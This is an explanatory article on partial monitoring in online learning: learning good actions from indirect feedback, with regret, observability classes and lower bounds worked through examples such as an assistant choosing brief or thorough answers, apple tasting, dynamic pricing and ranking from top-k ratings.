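# When can a learner infer the intended objective from indirect feedback alone?

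## What does it mean to learn a goal without seeing reward?

In learning from indirect feedback, a learner must choose good actions without ever seeing the reward or loss they produce. It sees only other signals, such as a reply, a silence, or a dropped connection, and must work out from them which actions serve its objective. The objective is what the learner is meant to achieve, expressed as a loss for every action in every situation. The mathematical theory of this problem is called partial monitoring. It belongs to online learning, the study of learners that make decisions round after round and learn as they go.

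*Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2000) illustrates the problem with a factory that can find out whether an item is defective only by destroying it, and that tries to avoid both shipping bad items and destroying good ones. The problem now also arises on a large scale in conversational AI. Only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), so developers mostly have to judge whether an answer helped by what the user did next.

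### An assistant that may ask

Suppose an assistant receives some requests that call for a brief answer and others that call for a thorough one, but the request doesn't indicate which. The assistant can answer briefly, answer thoroughly, or ask the user which they want. A wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0. Asking has a loss of c, which represents the user's time and irritation, whatever the user replies. Users never comment on an answer, so the assistant can learn which kind a user wants only by asking.

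| Action | Loss if the user wants brief | Loss if the user wants thorough | What the assistant observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| Answer thoroughly | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Ask | c | c | the wish |

This is a standard teaching example with the names changed. In the version in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), a spam filter can mark a message as spam, legitimate, or unknown.

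The user's wish on a given request is the *outcome*, the hidden fact that, together with the action, determines both the loss and the feedback. The two middle columns form the *loss matrix*. The last column is a compressed *feedback matrix*, which lists the symbol the assistant observes for every pair of action and outcome. The *latent reward* is the negative of the loss, and the assistant earns it on every request without seeing it. Both matrices are common knowledge from the start, so the assistant knows that a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1, but it cannot tell after answering whether it guessed wrong.

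How should one score such a learner? Total loss is a poor measure, because some sequences of wishes are harder than others, and an unlucky or hostile sequence can make any learner look bad. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give this as the reason for a comparative measure, *regret*: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with full knowledge of the sequence and then repeated every time. Write aₜ for the action and oₜ for the outcome in round t, and L for the loss matrix. Then the regret after T rounds is

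R(T) = Σ L(aₜ, oₜ) − minₐ Σ L(a, oₜ), with both sums running over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 requests call for a thorough answer, and that each question the assistant asks loses c = 0.4. Always answering thoroughly loses 30, always asking loses 40, and always answering briefly loses 70, so the benchmark is 30. An assistant that alternates blindly between brief and thorough loses about 50, for a regret of 20. Suppose instead that the assistant asks on the first ten requests, hears "thorough" seven times, and answers thoroughly from then on. It loses 4 on the questions and 27 on the remaining users who wanted brevity, for a regret of 1.

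That assistant still disappointed 27 people and doesn't know which ones. Regret measures the extra loss from not knowing the best fixed choice, and leaves out that choice's own loss. The benchmark also depends on c, the loss from asking a question. At c = 0.25, asking every time would lose only 25, so it would be the best fixed action.

The *minimax regret* of a problem is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against the worst possible sequence of outcomes. It depends on the problem and not on a particular algorithm, so theorists use it to measure how hard a problem is.

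### Full information, bandit feedback and indirect feedback

Online learning theory developed around two settings that give the learner more information. Under *full information*, the learner finds out the outcome after every round, whatever it did, and can work out the loss each of its other actions would have produced. Under *bandit feedback*, it sees only the loss of the action it took, like a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only what the machine he played paid out.

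| Action | Full information | Bandit feedback | Indirect feedback (the running example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | the wish | a loss of 0 or 1 | nothing |
| Answer thoroughly | the wish | a loss of 0 or 1 | nothing |
| Ask | the wish | a loss of c | the wish |

In the bandit column, an assistant that answers briefly and sees a loss of 1 can infer from the loss matrix that the user wanted a thorough answer. For the two answers, bandit feedback is therefore as good as full information. Antos and colleagues point out in a footnote that this can happen whenever the learner knows the loss matrix in advance, and that such games are therefore at most as hard as the classical bandit problem, where the learner doesn't know the matrix. If the assistant asks, its loss is c whatever the user wants, so seeing that loss teaches it nothing about the wish. The running example exactly reverses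 this pattern, because the assistant learns nothing from giving either answer, though one might serve the user, and can learn the wish only by asking, which serves nobody directly.

This situation arises in real systems. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a service that has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. For each prompt, the service can give the weak model's answer or pay to query the strong model, whose answer is assumed to be correct. Giving the weak answer incurs no loss if it is right and a loss greater than the price of a query if it is wrong. The service finds out whether the weak answer is right only if it queries the strong model.

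### Three things one might want

"Learning the goal" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

The most ambitious aim is to recover the whole objective, so that the learner knows the loss from every action in every situation it meets. A weaker aim is to know which action is best. A goal is *identifiable for a decision* when all the goals that fit the possible feedback share a best action, even if they differ in other ways. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a small game in which the learner can achieve the second aim but not the first. Their numbers fit a variant of the assistant that cannot ask questions, but whose users always reveal afterwards which kind of answer they wanted. In this variant, the loss from any answer is half a point higher for an exacting user than for an easygoing one.

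| | Wants thorough, exacting | Wants brief, exacting | Wants thorough, easygoing | Wants brief, easygoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a brief answer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Loss of a thorough answer | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Feedback after either answer | "thorough" | "brief" | "thorough" | "brief" |

Suppose the assistant hears "thorough" a thousand times in a row. Its users may all have been exacting or all easygoing, and more data will never reveal which, because both kinds produce the same signal. So the assistant cannot know whether a thorough answer has a loss of 1/2 or 0. But in both cases the brief answer's loss is exactly 1/2 higher, because the users' temper shifts both losses by the same amount. Regret consists entirely of such differences, so the assistant can compute its regret exactly while its actual loss remains unknown.

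The example shows why partial monitoring algorithms estimate the differences between actions' losses rather than the losses themselves. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such estimates sufficient, and essentially necessary, for finding the best action. The first aim requires more information than choosing an action does, and often more than the feedback can provide.

The third aim, keeping regret low along the way, differs from identifying the best action in the end. An assistant that asked ten thousand users before it answered anyone would know the better answer with near certainty, but every question would add to its regret. An assistant can also keep regret low without identifying the best action, because it needs to know less when a mistake would lose little reward. If 50.1% of requests call for a thorough answer, the wrong choice between the two answers loses only 0.002 in average reward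 per request. The assistant would need hundreds of thousands of questions to detect that majority, and for most purposes it would do better to pick either answer and never find out which was better.

### Many wishes or one goal

So far, what users want has varied from request to request. A reply to one question therefore settles that request but is weak evidence about the next, so the assistant has to learn how often users want thorough answers. Ten questions give only a rough estimate. If users wanted thorough answers only half the time, they would still say "thorough" seven or more times out of ten in about one run in six, so the assistant with a regret of 1 was somewhat lucky. Even if it knew the exact frequency, it would still have 30 losses in every hundred requests if it stopped asking.

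With the same tables, the problem is far easier if all the requests share one goal. Suppose they come from a single user who always wants thorough answers. Asking one question adds 0.4 to the regret and reveals the goal. Every later answer is right, so the regret stays at 0.4 however long the assistant works.

These two unknowns are easy to confuse because "what the user wants" can refer to either. An assistant that mistakes a passing wish for a standing goal will settle on an answer after one reply, and with the frequencies above, it will choose the worse one 30% of the time. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake will keep asking a question it already has the answer to.

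A fixed goal is formally a sequence of outcomes that never changes, so the general theory covers it. *Partial monitoring*, by Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), treats two models of how outcomes arise. In the adversarial model, an opponent chooses the whole sequence before the game begins and may choose any sequence. In the stochastic model, each outcome is drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the benchmark becomes the action with the smallest expected loss under that distribution. Balagopalan and colleagues study a case between a fixed goal and a shifting wish. Their learner sees a context, such as the text of the prompt, before it acts, and a fixed but unknown rule determines how often each outcome occurs in each context. For example, an assistant might learn that users mostly want brief answers to programming questions and thorough answers to medical ones, even though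 individual wishes vary. The benchmark is now the best action for each context instead of one action for all.

A fixed goal helps the learner only if some action reveals something about it. If the assistant cannot ask, for example, it cannot tell a user who always wants brief answers from one who always wants thorough ones. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) discusses this game under the name "matching pennies in the dark". The two goals produce identical feedback but require opposite actions, so whatever the learner does, its regret under at least one of them grows in proportion to time.

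### Signals whose meaning the learner must also find out

When the assistant asks and the user replies "thorough", the assistant knows what the word means. Partial monitoring always assumes that the learner can interpret feedback in this way. The learner knows the feedback matrix, so it can look up which outcomes produce which symbol. The symbols themselves may be arbitrary, and Bartók and colleagues remark that only the pattern of equal and different symbols in each row of the matrix matters.

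An assistant whose users reply in a private code, "A" or "B", might learn after many questions that 70% of the replies are A. The best answer is the thorough one if A means thorough, and the brief one if A means brief. Both meanings fit the replies perfectly, so the assistant still cannot choose between the two answers.

Users' reactions to a chatbot vary in how clearly they show what the user wants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a fairly clear example, in which a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a sentence, and complains of having asked for "YES or NO only". The user gives no grade, yet hardly anyone would misread the complaint. Copying an answer is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may simply not copy the text, and that some answers invite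 such reactions more than others, regardless of quality. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* finds that the length of a response strongly influences how users behave. In the running example, an assistant that tried to infer a taste for brevity from scrolling or reading time would therefore be using a signal that its own choice of length had already altered.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the problem of learning from feedback whose meaning is unknown. The learner sees a context, acts, and receives a feedback vector, such as a brain-signal recording or a user's idiosyncratic sounds of pleasure and annoyance. It has no feedback matrix, so it must learn both how to act and a *reward decoder*, a function that estimates the latent reward from the signal. This is possible only under further assumptions about how the signal arises.

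### How the theory developed

The use of regret to measure performance in repeated games goes back to James Hannan in the 1950s. Rustichini's *Minimizing Regret*, a 1998 working paper published in a journal in 1999, studied games in which a player cannot see the opponent's move and observes only a random signal that depends on both players' moves. His benchmark was easier to meet than the one above. As Lattimore explains it, the learner competes with the best guarantee available to someone who knows only how often each action produces each signal. An assistant that cannot ask can always toss a coin and lose 1/2 per request on average, whatever its users want. It then has no regret by Rustichini's standard, though its regret by the usual standard may be very large.

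Most later work adopted the stricter benchmark. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001) regarded the separation of feedback from reward as the most notable feature of their approach. They proved that for every finite game, either some algorithm keeps regret to roughly T^(3/4), or every algorithm suffers regret proportional to T on some sequence. In *Regret minimization under partial monitoring*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006) improved the T^(3/4) bound to T^(2/3) and showed that for some games nothing better is possible. Other games were known to allow √T, and they left open what separates the two groups. Antos and colleagues answered this for almost all games with two outcomes. Bartók and colleagues (2014) extended the answer to any finite number of outcomes and sorted games into four classes. For adversarial outcomes, however, their proof left out games with certain actions that are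 never the only best choice but may still be informative. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these remaining games in 2018 and repaired several errors in the earlier proofs.

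## Which feedback structures make the right choice learnable?

A game's class depends on which action is best at which outcome frequencies, and on whether the feedback reveals the differences in loss between actions that could be best. Anyone with the loss and feedback matrices can check both before the first round.

### When each action is best

In the running example, let p be the share of users who want a thorough answer. A brief answer has an average loss of p, a thorough answer 1 − p, and asking c. If c = 0.25, the brief answer is best when p is at most 0.25, the thorough answer when p is at least 0.75, and asking in between. The *cell* of an action is the set of outcome frequencies at which no other action has a smaller average loss. With two outcomes, the possible frequencies form a line from 0 to 1, and the cells are intervals on that line.

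```
p =       0         0.25      0.5       0.75      1
c = 0     |                  ask                  |
c = 0.25  |  brief  |        ask        |thorough |
c = 0.5   |       brief       |     thorough      |
c = 0.7   |       brief       |     thorough      |
```

At c = 0.5, asking ties with both answers at the single point p = 0.5. At c = 0.7, it is never best.

Even when a hostile opponent picks the outcomes, the total loss from repeating one action depends only on how often each outcome occurs.

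Bartók and colleagues sort actions by their cells. An action is *Pareto-optimal* if its cell has full dimension, which on a line means an interval, not a point. It is *degenerate* if its cell is only part of another action's cell, as with asking at c = 0.5, and *dominated* if its cell is empty, as with asking at c = 0.7. Someone who knew the frequencies would not need degenerate or dominated actions, but a learner may need them because they can be informative.

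Two Pareto-optimal actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a border that has one dimension fewer than the cells. On the line, that border is a point. At c = 0.25, asking is a neighbour of both answers, but the answers are not neighbours of each other. They are neighbours when c is at least 0.5.

With three outcomes, the frequencies fill a triangle, the cells are polygons, and two actions are neighbours only if their cells share an edge. One of the games in Lattimore and Szepesvári can describe an assistant with some users who want neither a brief nor a thorough answer. Either answer loses 1 with such a user, and asking loses 1/2 with every user. The brief answer is best if at least half of all users want brevity, and the thorough answer is best if at least half want thoroughness. The two answers are not neighbours, because their cells touch only at the point where exactly half of users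 want each. Everywhere else, the cell for asking lies between them. Adding the third kind of user therefore makes asking at a loss of 1/2 Pareto-optimal, whereas it was degenerate with only the first two kinds.

Neighbours matter because a learner's close decisions are between them. Once the learner has narrowed the frequencies to a small region around a border, the two actions on either side are usually the only candidates left.

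### What the feedback must reveal

To choose between actions a and b, the learner needs to estimate the difference between their losses. It can do so if there is a *witness function* v, which assigns a number to each pair of action and feedback symbol such that

Σᵢ v(i, Φ(i, o)) = L(a, o) − L(b, o) for every outcome o.

Here L is the loss matrix, Φ is the feedback matrix, and i runs over all actions. For every outcome, the numbers attached to the symbols that the various actions would produce must add up to the loss difference. For the brief answer against the thorough one, this function works:

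| Action | Feedback | v |
|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | nothing | 0 |
| Answer thoroughly | nothing | 0 |
| Ask | "brief" | −1 |
| Ask | "thorough" | +1 |

If the user wants brevity, the numbers add up to −1, and the loss for a brief answer is indeed 1 lower than for a thorough one. If the user wants thoroughness, they add up to +1.

The learner takes only one action per request, so it never sees all the symbols in the sum. It can still estimate the sum by choosing actions at random and dividing each term it observes by the probability of the action it took. Suppose the assistant asks on a random tenth of requests. It scores +10 for each reply of "thorough", −10 for each "brief", and 0 when it doesn't ask. If 70% of users want thorough answers, the average score is 0.1 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 0.4. This equals the gap between the brief answer's average loss of 0.7 and the thorough answer's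 0.3, even though the assistant never observes a loss.

A game is *globally observable* if every pair of neighbours has a witness function. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) shows that this is enough to compare any two Pareto-optimal actions, because the differences add up along a path of neighbours.

*Local observability* is stricter. It requires every pair of neighbours to have a witness function that can be nonzero only for the two neighbours and any action that is best wherever both of them are. At the border between the neighbours, these actions all have the same average loss, so a learner that is unsure which side it is on loses little by using them to find out. If a game is globally but not locally observable, the learner must sometimes take an action that loses a fixed amount more than the two neighbours, even where the neighbours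 tie.

An equivalent test uses linear algebra. The *signal matrix* of an action has a row for every symbol and a column for every outcome, with a 1 where the outcome produces the symbol and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the outcome frequencies gives the symbol frequencies under that action, which are the most a learner can find out from the action, however many times it is played. The game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the difference between their rows of the loss matrix is a weighted sum of rows from the signal matrices of all actions. For local observability, the sum may use only the signal matrices of the actions that the stricter condition allows.

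In the running example, each answer contributes the row (1, 1), and asking contributes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The brief answer's losses minus the thorough answer's are (−1, 1), which equals −1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). The weights −1 and 1 are the values of the witness function. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) proves that the two definitions always agree.

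The same test shows why a learner can sometimes estimate loss differences but not losses. In the earlier variant with exacting and easygoing users, the stack contains only the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), because users reveal their wish but not whether they are exacting or easygoing. The brief answer's losses are (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), which is not a weighted sum of the two rows because every such sum has equal first and third entries. The difference between the two answers' losses is (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2), which the learner can estimate because it is half the first row minus half the second.

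If the difference fails the test, two sets of frequencies produce identical feedback under every action but call for different choices. This can happen even when only two outcomes are indistinguishable. Bartók and colleagues give a game with two actions and six outcomes, with losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for one action and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for the other. Both actions reveal the first four outcomes exactly, but the fifth and sixth produce the same symbol. Suppose the learner observes the first outcome in 45% of rounds and the shared symbol in the rest. If the shared symbol always stands for the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.6 per round. If it always stands for the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which action is better.

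### The four classes

Lattimore and Szepesvári proved the complete form of the classification theorem, which relates these conditions to minimax regret. The last column gives the growth term for a million rounds, omitting game-dependent factors.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret grows like | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | one action is best at all frequencies, so there are no neighbours | 0 | 0 |
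| Easy | there are neighbours, and the game is locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | the game is globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | the game is not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

In easy and hard games, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does about as well as the best fixed action. In a hopeless game, the average regret may never shrink. The theorem therefore shows that global observability determines whether the right choice is learnable, and local observability determines whether it is learnable at the faster rate.

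No finite game has a rate between these four. But Lattimore showed that with infinitely many outcomes, games exist for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, as *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) recounts. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that the boundary between easy and hard games stays the same, at least in terms of growth with T, when the learner sees a prompt or other side information before acting.

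### The price of a question

The running example moves through all four classes as the loss for asking changes, reaching the last when the option to ask is removed. Lattimore and Szepesvári work out the classes for their spam filter, which has the same matrices.

At c = 0, asking is best whatever users want. The assistant can ask every time and have no regret, so the game is trivial.

When c is strictly between 0 and 1/2, asking lies between the brief and thorough answers on the line, so the neighbouring pairs are (brief, ask) and (ask, thorough). The witness functions for both pairs use only the replies to questions and are zero for everything else.

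| Reply to a question | Brief minus ask | Ask minus thorough | Brief minus thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brief" | −c | c − 1 | −1 |
| "thorough" | 1 − c | c | 1 |

Each of the first two columns uses only an action from its own pair, so the game is locally observable and therefore easy. The last column is the sum of the first two and equals the earlier witness function. At c = 1/2 the two answers become neighbours, and neither reveals anything. But asking is still best at the one point where the two answers tie, so the learner may use it under the definition of local observability, and the game remains easy.

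When c is above 1/2, asking is no longer in that set. The brief and thorough answers are still neighbours, and only a question can distinguish them. The game is hard because a question now loses c − 1/2 more than a guess even at p = 0.5, where the assistant most needs to ask. With c = 0.7, the extra loss is 0.2 per question.

Raising the penalty for asking, c, further never makes the game hopeless. Even at c = 100, a question still reveals the wish, and an assistant that asks rarely enough can bring its average regret towards zero. But if the designer removes the option to ask, the stack contains only the row (1, 1). No multiple of that row equals (−1, 1), so the game is hopeless.

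The jump at c = 1/2 is less abrupt in practice than the class names suggest, because the classes describe how regret grows in the long run rather than its size after a particular number of rounds. At c = 0.51, a question loses only 0.01 more than a guess at the border, and over a few hundred requests the game is almost the same as at c = 0.5.

### Apples, spam and prices

When there are only two outcomes, every action reveals either everything or nothing, and Antos and colleagues use this to simplify the test. Line up the Pareto-optimal actions in the order in which their cells appear on the line. If two neighbours both reveal nothing, the game is hard or hopeless, depending on whether some other action is revealing. Otherwise it is easy. (Their rule leaves out games with a degenerate revealing action, such as the running example at exactly c = 1/2.)

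*Apple tasting* is a standard example in which an orchard can sell each apple or taste it. Selling a rotten apple loses 1, and so does tasting a healthy one, since the orchard can no longer sell it. Only tasting reveals the apple's condition. Selling is best if fewer than half the apples are rotten and tasting is best if more than half are, so the two actions are neighbours. Since tasting is revealing, the game is easy. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives the same √T rate for random and adversarial apples.

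In their spam filter, the learner loses 1 for each wrong label and 1 for each request for the correct label. This is the running example with c = 1, and it is a hard game. Before their work, it was the only specific game for which anyone had proved that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3).

In both the orchard and the spam filter, the learner can accept a loss to find out the truth. Tasting is sometimes the best action even apart from what it reveals, because a rotten apple shouldn't be sold, whereas requesting a label for every message is never the best policy. The service from the previous section that chooses between a weak and a strong language model is like the orchard, because the query that checks the weak answer also gives the user a correct one. If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a query, always querying is the best policy when the weak model errs on more than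 a quarter of prompts. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore identify the problem as apple tasting.

With more outcomes, a game can be hard even though every action gives some feedback. In *dynamic pricing*, a seller names a price without knowing the most the customer would pay. If the price is above that maximum, there is no sale and the seller loses a fixed amount. Otherwise, the loss is the difference between the maximum and the price. The seller sees only whether the customer buys. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives a version with three prices in which a missed sale loses 2.

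| Price | Customer pays up to 1 | Customer pays up to 2 | Customer pays up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, sale | 1, sale | 2, sale |
| 2 | 2, no sale | 0, sale | 1, sale |
| 3 | 2, no sale | 2, no sale | 0, sale |

Suppose half the customers would pay at most 1 and the other half at most 3. Prices 1 and 3 then tie with an average loss of 1, while price 2 has an average loss of 1.5. To choose between prices 1 and 3, the seller must know how many customers have a maximum of 1 and how many have a maximum of 2, because the two groups affect the difference in loss by different amounts. Both groups buy at price 1 and neither buys at price 3, so the seller can only tell them apart by charging 2, which has a higher loss in this market. Bartók and colleagues show that neighbouring prices are locally observable but pairs further apart are not, and that one such pair is enough to make the whole game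 hard.

### A fixed goal seen from a few angles

A finite game needs a separate column for each combination of a goal's aspects, so it becomes unwieldy when there are many aspects. Kirschner and colleagues study a linear version that avoids this problem. The goal is a fixed but unknown vector θ. Each action a has a known feature vector φₐ and earns the latent reward ⟨φₐ, θ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. The learner sees Mₐθ plus noise, where Mₐ is a known matrix. Each action therefore gives noisy information about certain projections of θ, which may not include the one that determines the action's reward. If φₐ is the only row of Mₐ for every action, the learner sees its reward plus noise, as in an ordinary linear bandit. A finite game with random outcomes also fits this form, with the outcome frequencies as θ and the signal matrices as Mₐ.

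The game is globally observable if, for every two actions that could be uniquely best, the difference φₐ − φ_b is a weighted sum of rows of the observation matrices. Local observability again restricts which actions may contribute. Di Gennaro and colleagues, who allow the hidden vector to change from round to round, state this as a requirement that, for any possible goal, the learner can compare an action with the best one using only actions that do at least as well as that action. With finitely many actions, the same four classes follow. With a continuum of actions, the rate also depends on how curved the set of actions is, and Kirschner and colleagues call a full classification an open question.

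How easily the right choice can be learned depends heavily on the available actions. Suppose an assistant can add either an example or a diagram to its answers, and θ = (θ₁, θ₂) gives the value of each to its one user. After every answer, the user's remarks give a noisy measurement of θ₁ − θ₂, which is how much more the user values examples than diagrams. The two actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the remarks measure θ along exactly their difference, (1, −1). This makes the game easy, although the assistant never learns what either addition is worth.

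Now suppose the learner can also give a plain answer, with features (0, 0). An example is best for a user with θ = (2, 1), while the plain answer is best for a user with θ = (−1, −2), who finds both additions distracting. Both users make the same remarks because θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 for each, so the learner cannot tell which answer is best. Adding the plain answer has therefore made the game hopeless, even though the feedback is unchanged.

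Knowledge about the possible goals can make the game easy again. If the assistant can assume that additions never do harm, so that θ₁ and θ₂ are at least 0, then the plain answer is never uniquely best and the game is easy. Kirschner and colleagues make the same point with a game that gives no feedback. It is trivial if θ must be a list of frequencies and hopeless if θ may be any vector of length at most 1. Their general condition therefore depends only on the directions in which two possible goals can differ. A learner that relies on such a restriction can go wrong if the restriction is false.

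Feedback can also come from comparisons. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two options at once, earns both rewards, and sees only the noisy difference between them. This is enough for local observability because the pair's reward lies halfway between what the learner would earn by choosing either option twice, so comparing two tied options loses nothing. If only certain pairs are available, the learner may have to link two good options through a chain of comparisons with worse ones. Kirschner and colleagues show that the game is globally observable exactly when such chains connect all the options that could be best, and they obtain the slower T^(2/3) rate for it.

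A game can belong to the easy class and still give poor feedback. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe a learner that observes a blend of its own loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε. The game is easy for every ε above 0, because subtracting two observations and dividing by ε gives the loss difference. But at ε = 0.01, the learner has to multiply the difference between observations by 100. This game is in the same class as one where the learner sees its losses directly, though the constant in front of √T may be far larger.

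### Ranking a list from its top

Developers usually have some freedom in how they measure success, and their choice can determine whether a given signal is enough to learn from. For example, *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (Chaudhuri and Tewari, 2016) describes an app that suggests a list of activities to reduce stress, such as walking, meditating, or watching relaxing videos. Users look through the whole list but don't want to rate every entry, so the app asks them to rate only the first one or two, even though its goal is to order the whole list well.

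In their model, the learner ranks m fixed items for each user. Each item is either relevant to that user or not, and the learner sees the relevance of only the top k items. With ten items, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings and 1,024 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant items. The feedback is the same for every measure of success, but the loss matrix changes with the measure, so the results do too. Chaudhuri and Tewari settled several cases for k = 1, and Zhang and Tewari settled the remaining cases for the measures in the first three rows below. The table assumes at least three items.

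| Measure | What it counts | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss and sum loss | pairs with an irrelevant item above a relevant one; positions of the relevant items, added up | T^(2/3) for k up to m − 2, √T for k = m − 1 and m |
| Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) | relevant items, each weighted by 1/log₂(1 + position) | T^(2/3) for k up to m − 2, √T for k = m − 1 and m |
| Precision@n | relevant items among the first n | √T for every k |
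| AUC, NDCG and average precision | normalized versions of pairwise loss, DCG and Precision@n | T for k = 1 |

Pairwise loss and sum loss share a row because they always give the same regret.

DCG and Precision@n differ because different rankings are neighbours under each. Under DCG, every change of order affects the score, and two rankings are neighbours if they differ by one swap of adjacent items. A local comparison may use only those two rankings. If users rate both of the swapped positions, either ranking reveals both items. If users rate only the upper position, each ranking reveals one item, and the two rankings together are enough. If users rate neither position, neither ranking reveals anything about the items, and the learner has to move them up the list and accept a worse order meanwhile. The game is therefore hard with ten items and ratings for the top eight, because neither ranking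 reveals the last two items, but a ninth rating makes it easy.

Precision@n ignores the order within the first n places. The learner can therefore move any of those n items to the top and see that item's rating without increasing the loss. Rankings that differ only in this order have the same losses but give different feedback, so a designer who removed them as redundant would prevent the learner from getting this information without extra loss.

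Normalization causes a more serious problem. NDCG divides each user's DCG by the highest value possible for that user, so that a perfect list scores 1 for everybody. *Online Ranking with Top-1 Feedback* (2014) shows that global observability fails for NDCG and the other normalized measures when k = 1. Chaudhuri and Tewari's intuition is that normalization prevents an unbiased estimate of relevance. The normalizing factor depends on which items are relevant to the same person, but ratings of the top item reveal only how often each item is relevant.

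Two imaginary groups of users illustrate this. In group A, half the users benefit only from walking, and the other half benefit from both meditation and videos. In group B, half benefit only from meditation, and the other half from both walking and videos. Each activity suits exactly half the users in both groups, so whichever activity the app puts first gets a good rating half the time. Under NDCG, the order walking, meditation, videos has an average score of about 0.85 in group A, the best possible there, but only 0.78 in group B. Swapping walking and meditation in this order swaps the two scores. Since the app cannot tell the groups apart, in at least one group its regret must grow in proportion to the number of users. Under plain DCG, every order scores the same in both groups, so the app has no regret.

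The obstacle remains when the items vary from query to query. Learners in that setting usually minimize a smoother substitute for the ranking measure. Chaudhuri and Tewari prove that with top-1 feedback, regret still grows in proportion to T for every substitute that would yield the best NDCG if minimized.

A developer could avoid this problem by optimizing DCG, which is learnable from the same ratings. But DCG gives more weight to users with many relevant items, while NDCG gives every user the same maximum score, so the switch changes how much each user counts. Collecting a second rating might be better, since it would at least distinguish group A from group B. Neither paper determines how much feedback the normalized measures need in general.

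## How much loss is unavoidable while learning?

A proof that high regret is unavoidable must cover every possible algorithm, not just the known ones. The proofs therefore compare two possible worlds that call for different actions but give the learner nearly the same feedback. A learner that cannot tell which world it is in must do badly in at least one of them. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) use this comparison in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* to derive all three rates, T, T^(2/3) and √T, for games in which the goal is a fixed hidden vector. The rate depends on how far apart the two worlds are and how much the learner loses by finding out which one it is in.

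### Two goals with identical feedback

Suppose two goals, g and h, produce the same feedback under every action but share no best action. The gap Δ_g(a) is the loss of action a under g minus the smallest loss of any action under g. Δ_h(a) is defined the same way for h. Since no action is best for both goals, Δ_g(a) + Δ_h(a) is positive for every action. Let δ be the smallest of these sums.

The learner bases its choices on past feedback and perhaps on coin tosses of its own. The feedback is the same under both goals, so on average it takes each action equally often under both. If N(a) is that average number, then

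R_g + R_h = Σₐ N(a) [Δ_g(a) + Δ_h(a)] ≥ δT,

because the numbers N(a) add up to T. The larger of the two regrets is therefore at least δT/2.

For the assistant that cannot ask, the two possible goals are to always give brief answers and to always give thorough ones. Each answer has a gap of 0 under one goal and 1 under the other, so δ = 1 and the regret is at least T/2 under one of the goals. Over a million requests, this means at least 500,000 wrong answers. Tossing a coin before each answer gives a regret of exactly T/2 under either goal, so the bound cannot be improved.

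Plentiful feedback can still be useless for choosing an action. Kirschner and colleagues compare a goal θ, for which every available measurement is zero, with −θ. Such a goal exists in the example of the assistant that can add an example, a diagram or nothing to its answers. The user's remarks measure θ₁ − θ₂, which is zero both for θ = (1, 1), a user who values both additions, and for θ = (−1, −1), a user whom both distract. Each action's gaps for these two users add up to 1, so the regret is again at least T/2 with one of them, even if both comment on every answer.

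The bound δT/2 weights the two worlds equally, but other weights can give a higher bound. In the earlier game with six outcomes, the first action is better by 0.6 per round in one world and the second is better by 0.5 in the other. Equal weights give a bound of 0.25 per round. Weights of 5/11 on the first world and 6/11 on the second make both actions equally good on average and raise the bound to 3/11, or about 0.27. A learner that takes the first action in six rounds out of eleven has exactly this regret in both worlds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves that, when the number of actions is finite, the minimax regret always equals the highest average regret that an opponent can force by drawing the outcome sequence from a distribution the learner knows. Averaging over worlds therefore gives a tight bound if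 the worlds and weights are chosen correctly.

### The price of a question

The assistant can now ask questions again, each at a loss of c = 0.7. The share of users who want thorough answers is 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. In each world, the better answer has an expected loss 2ε lower than the worse one per request, and asking a question adds at least 0.2 to the expected loss compared with giving the better answer.

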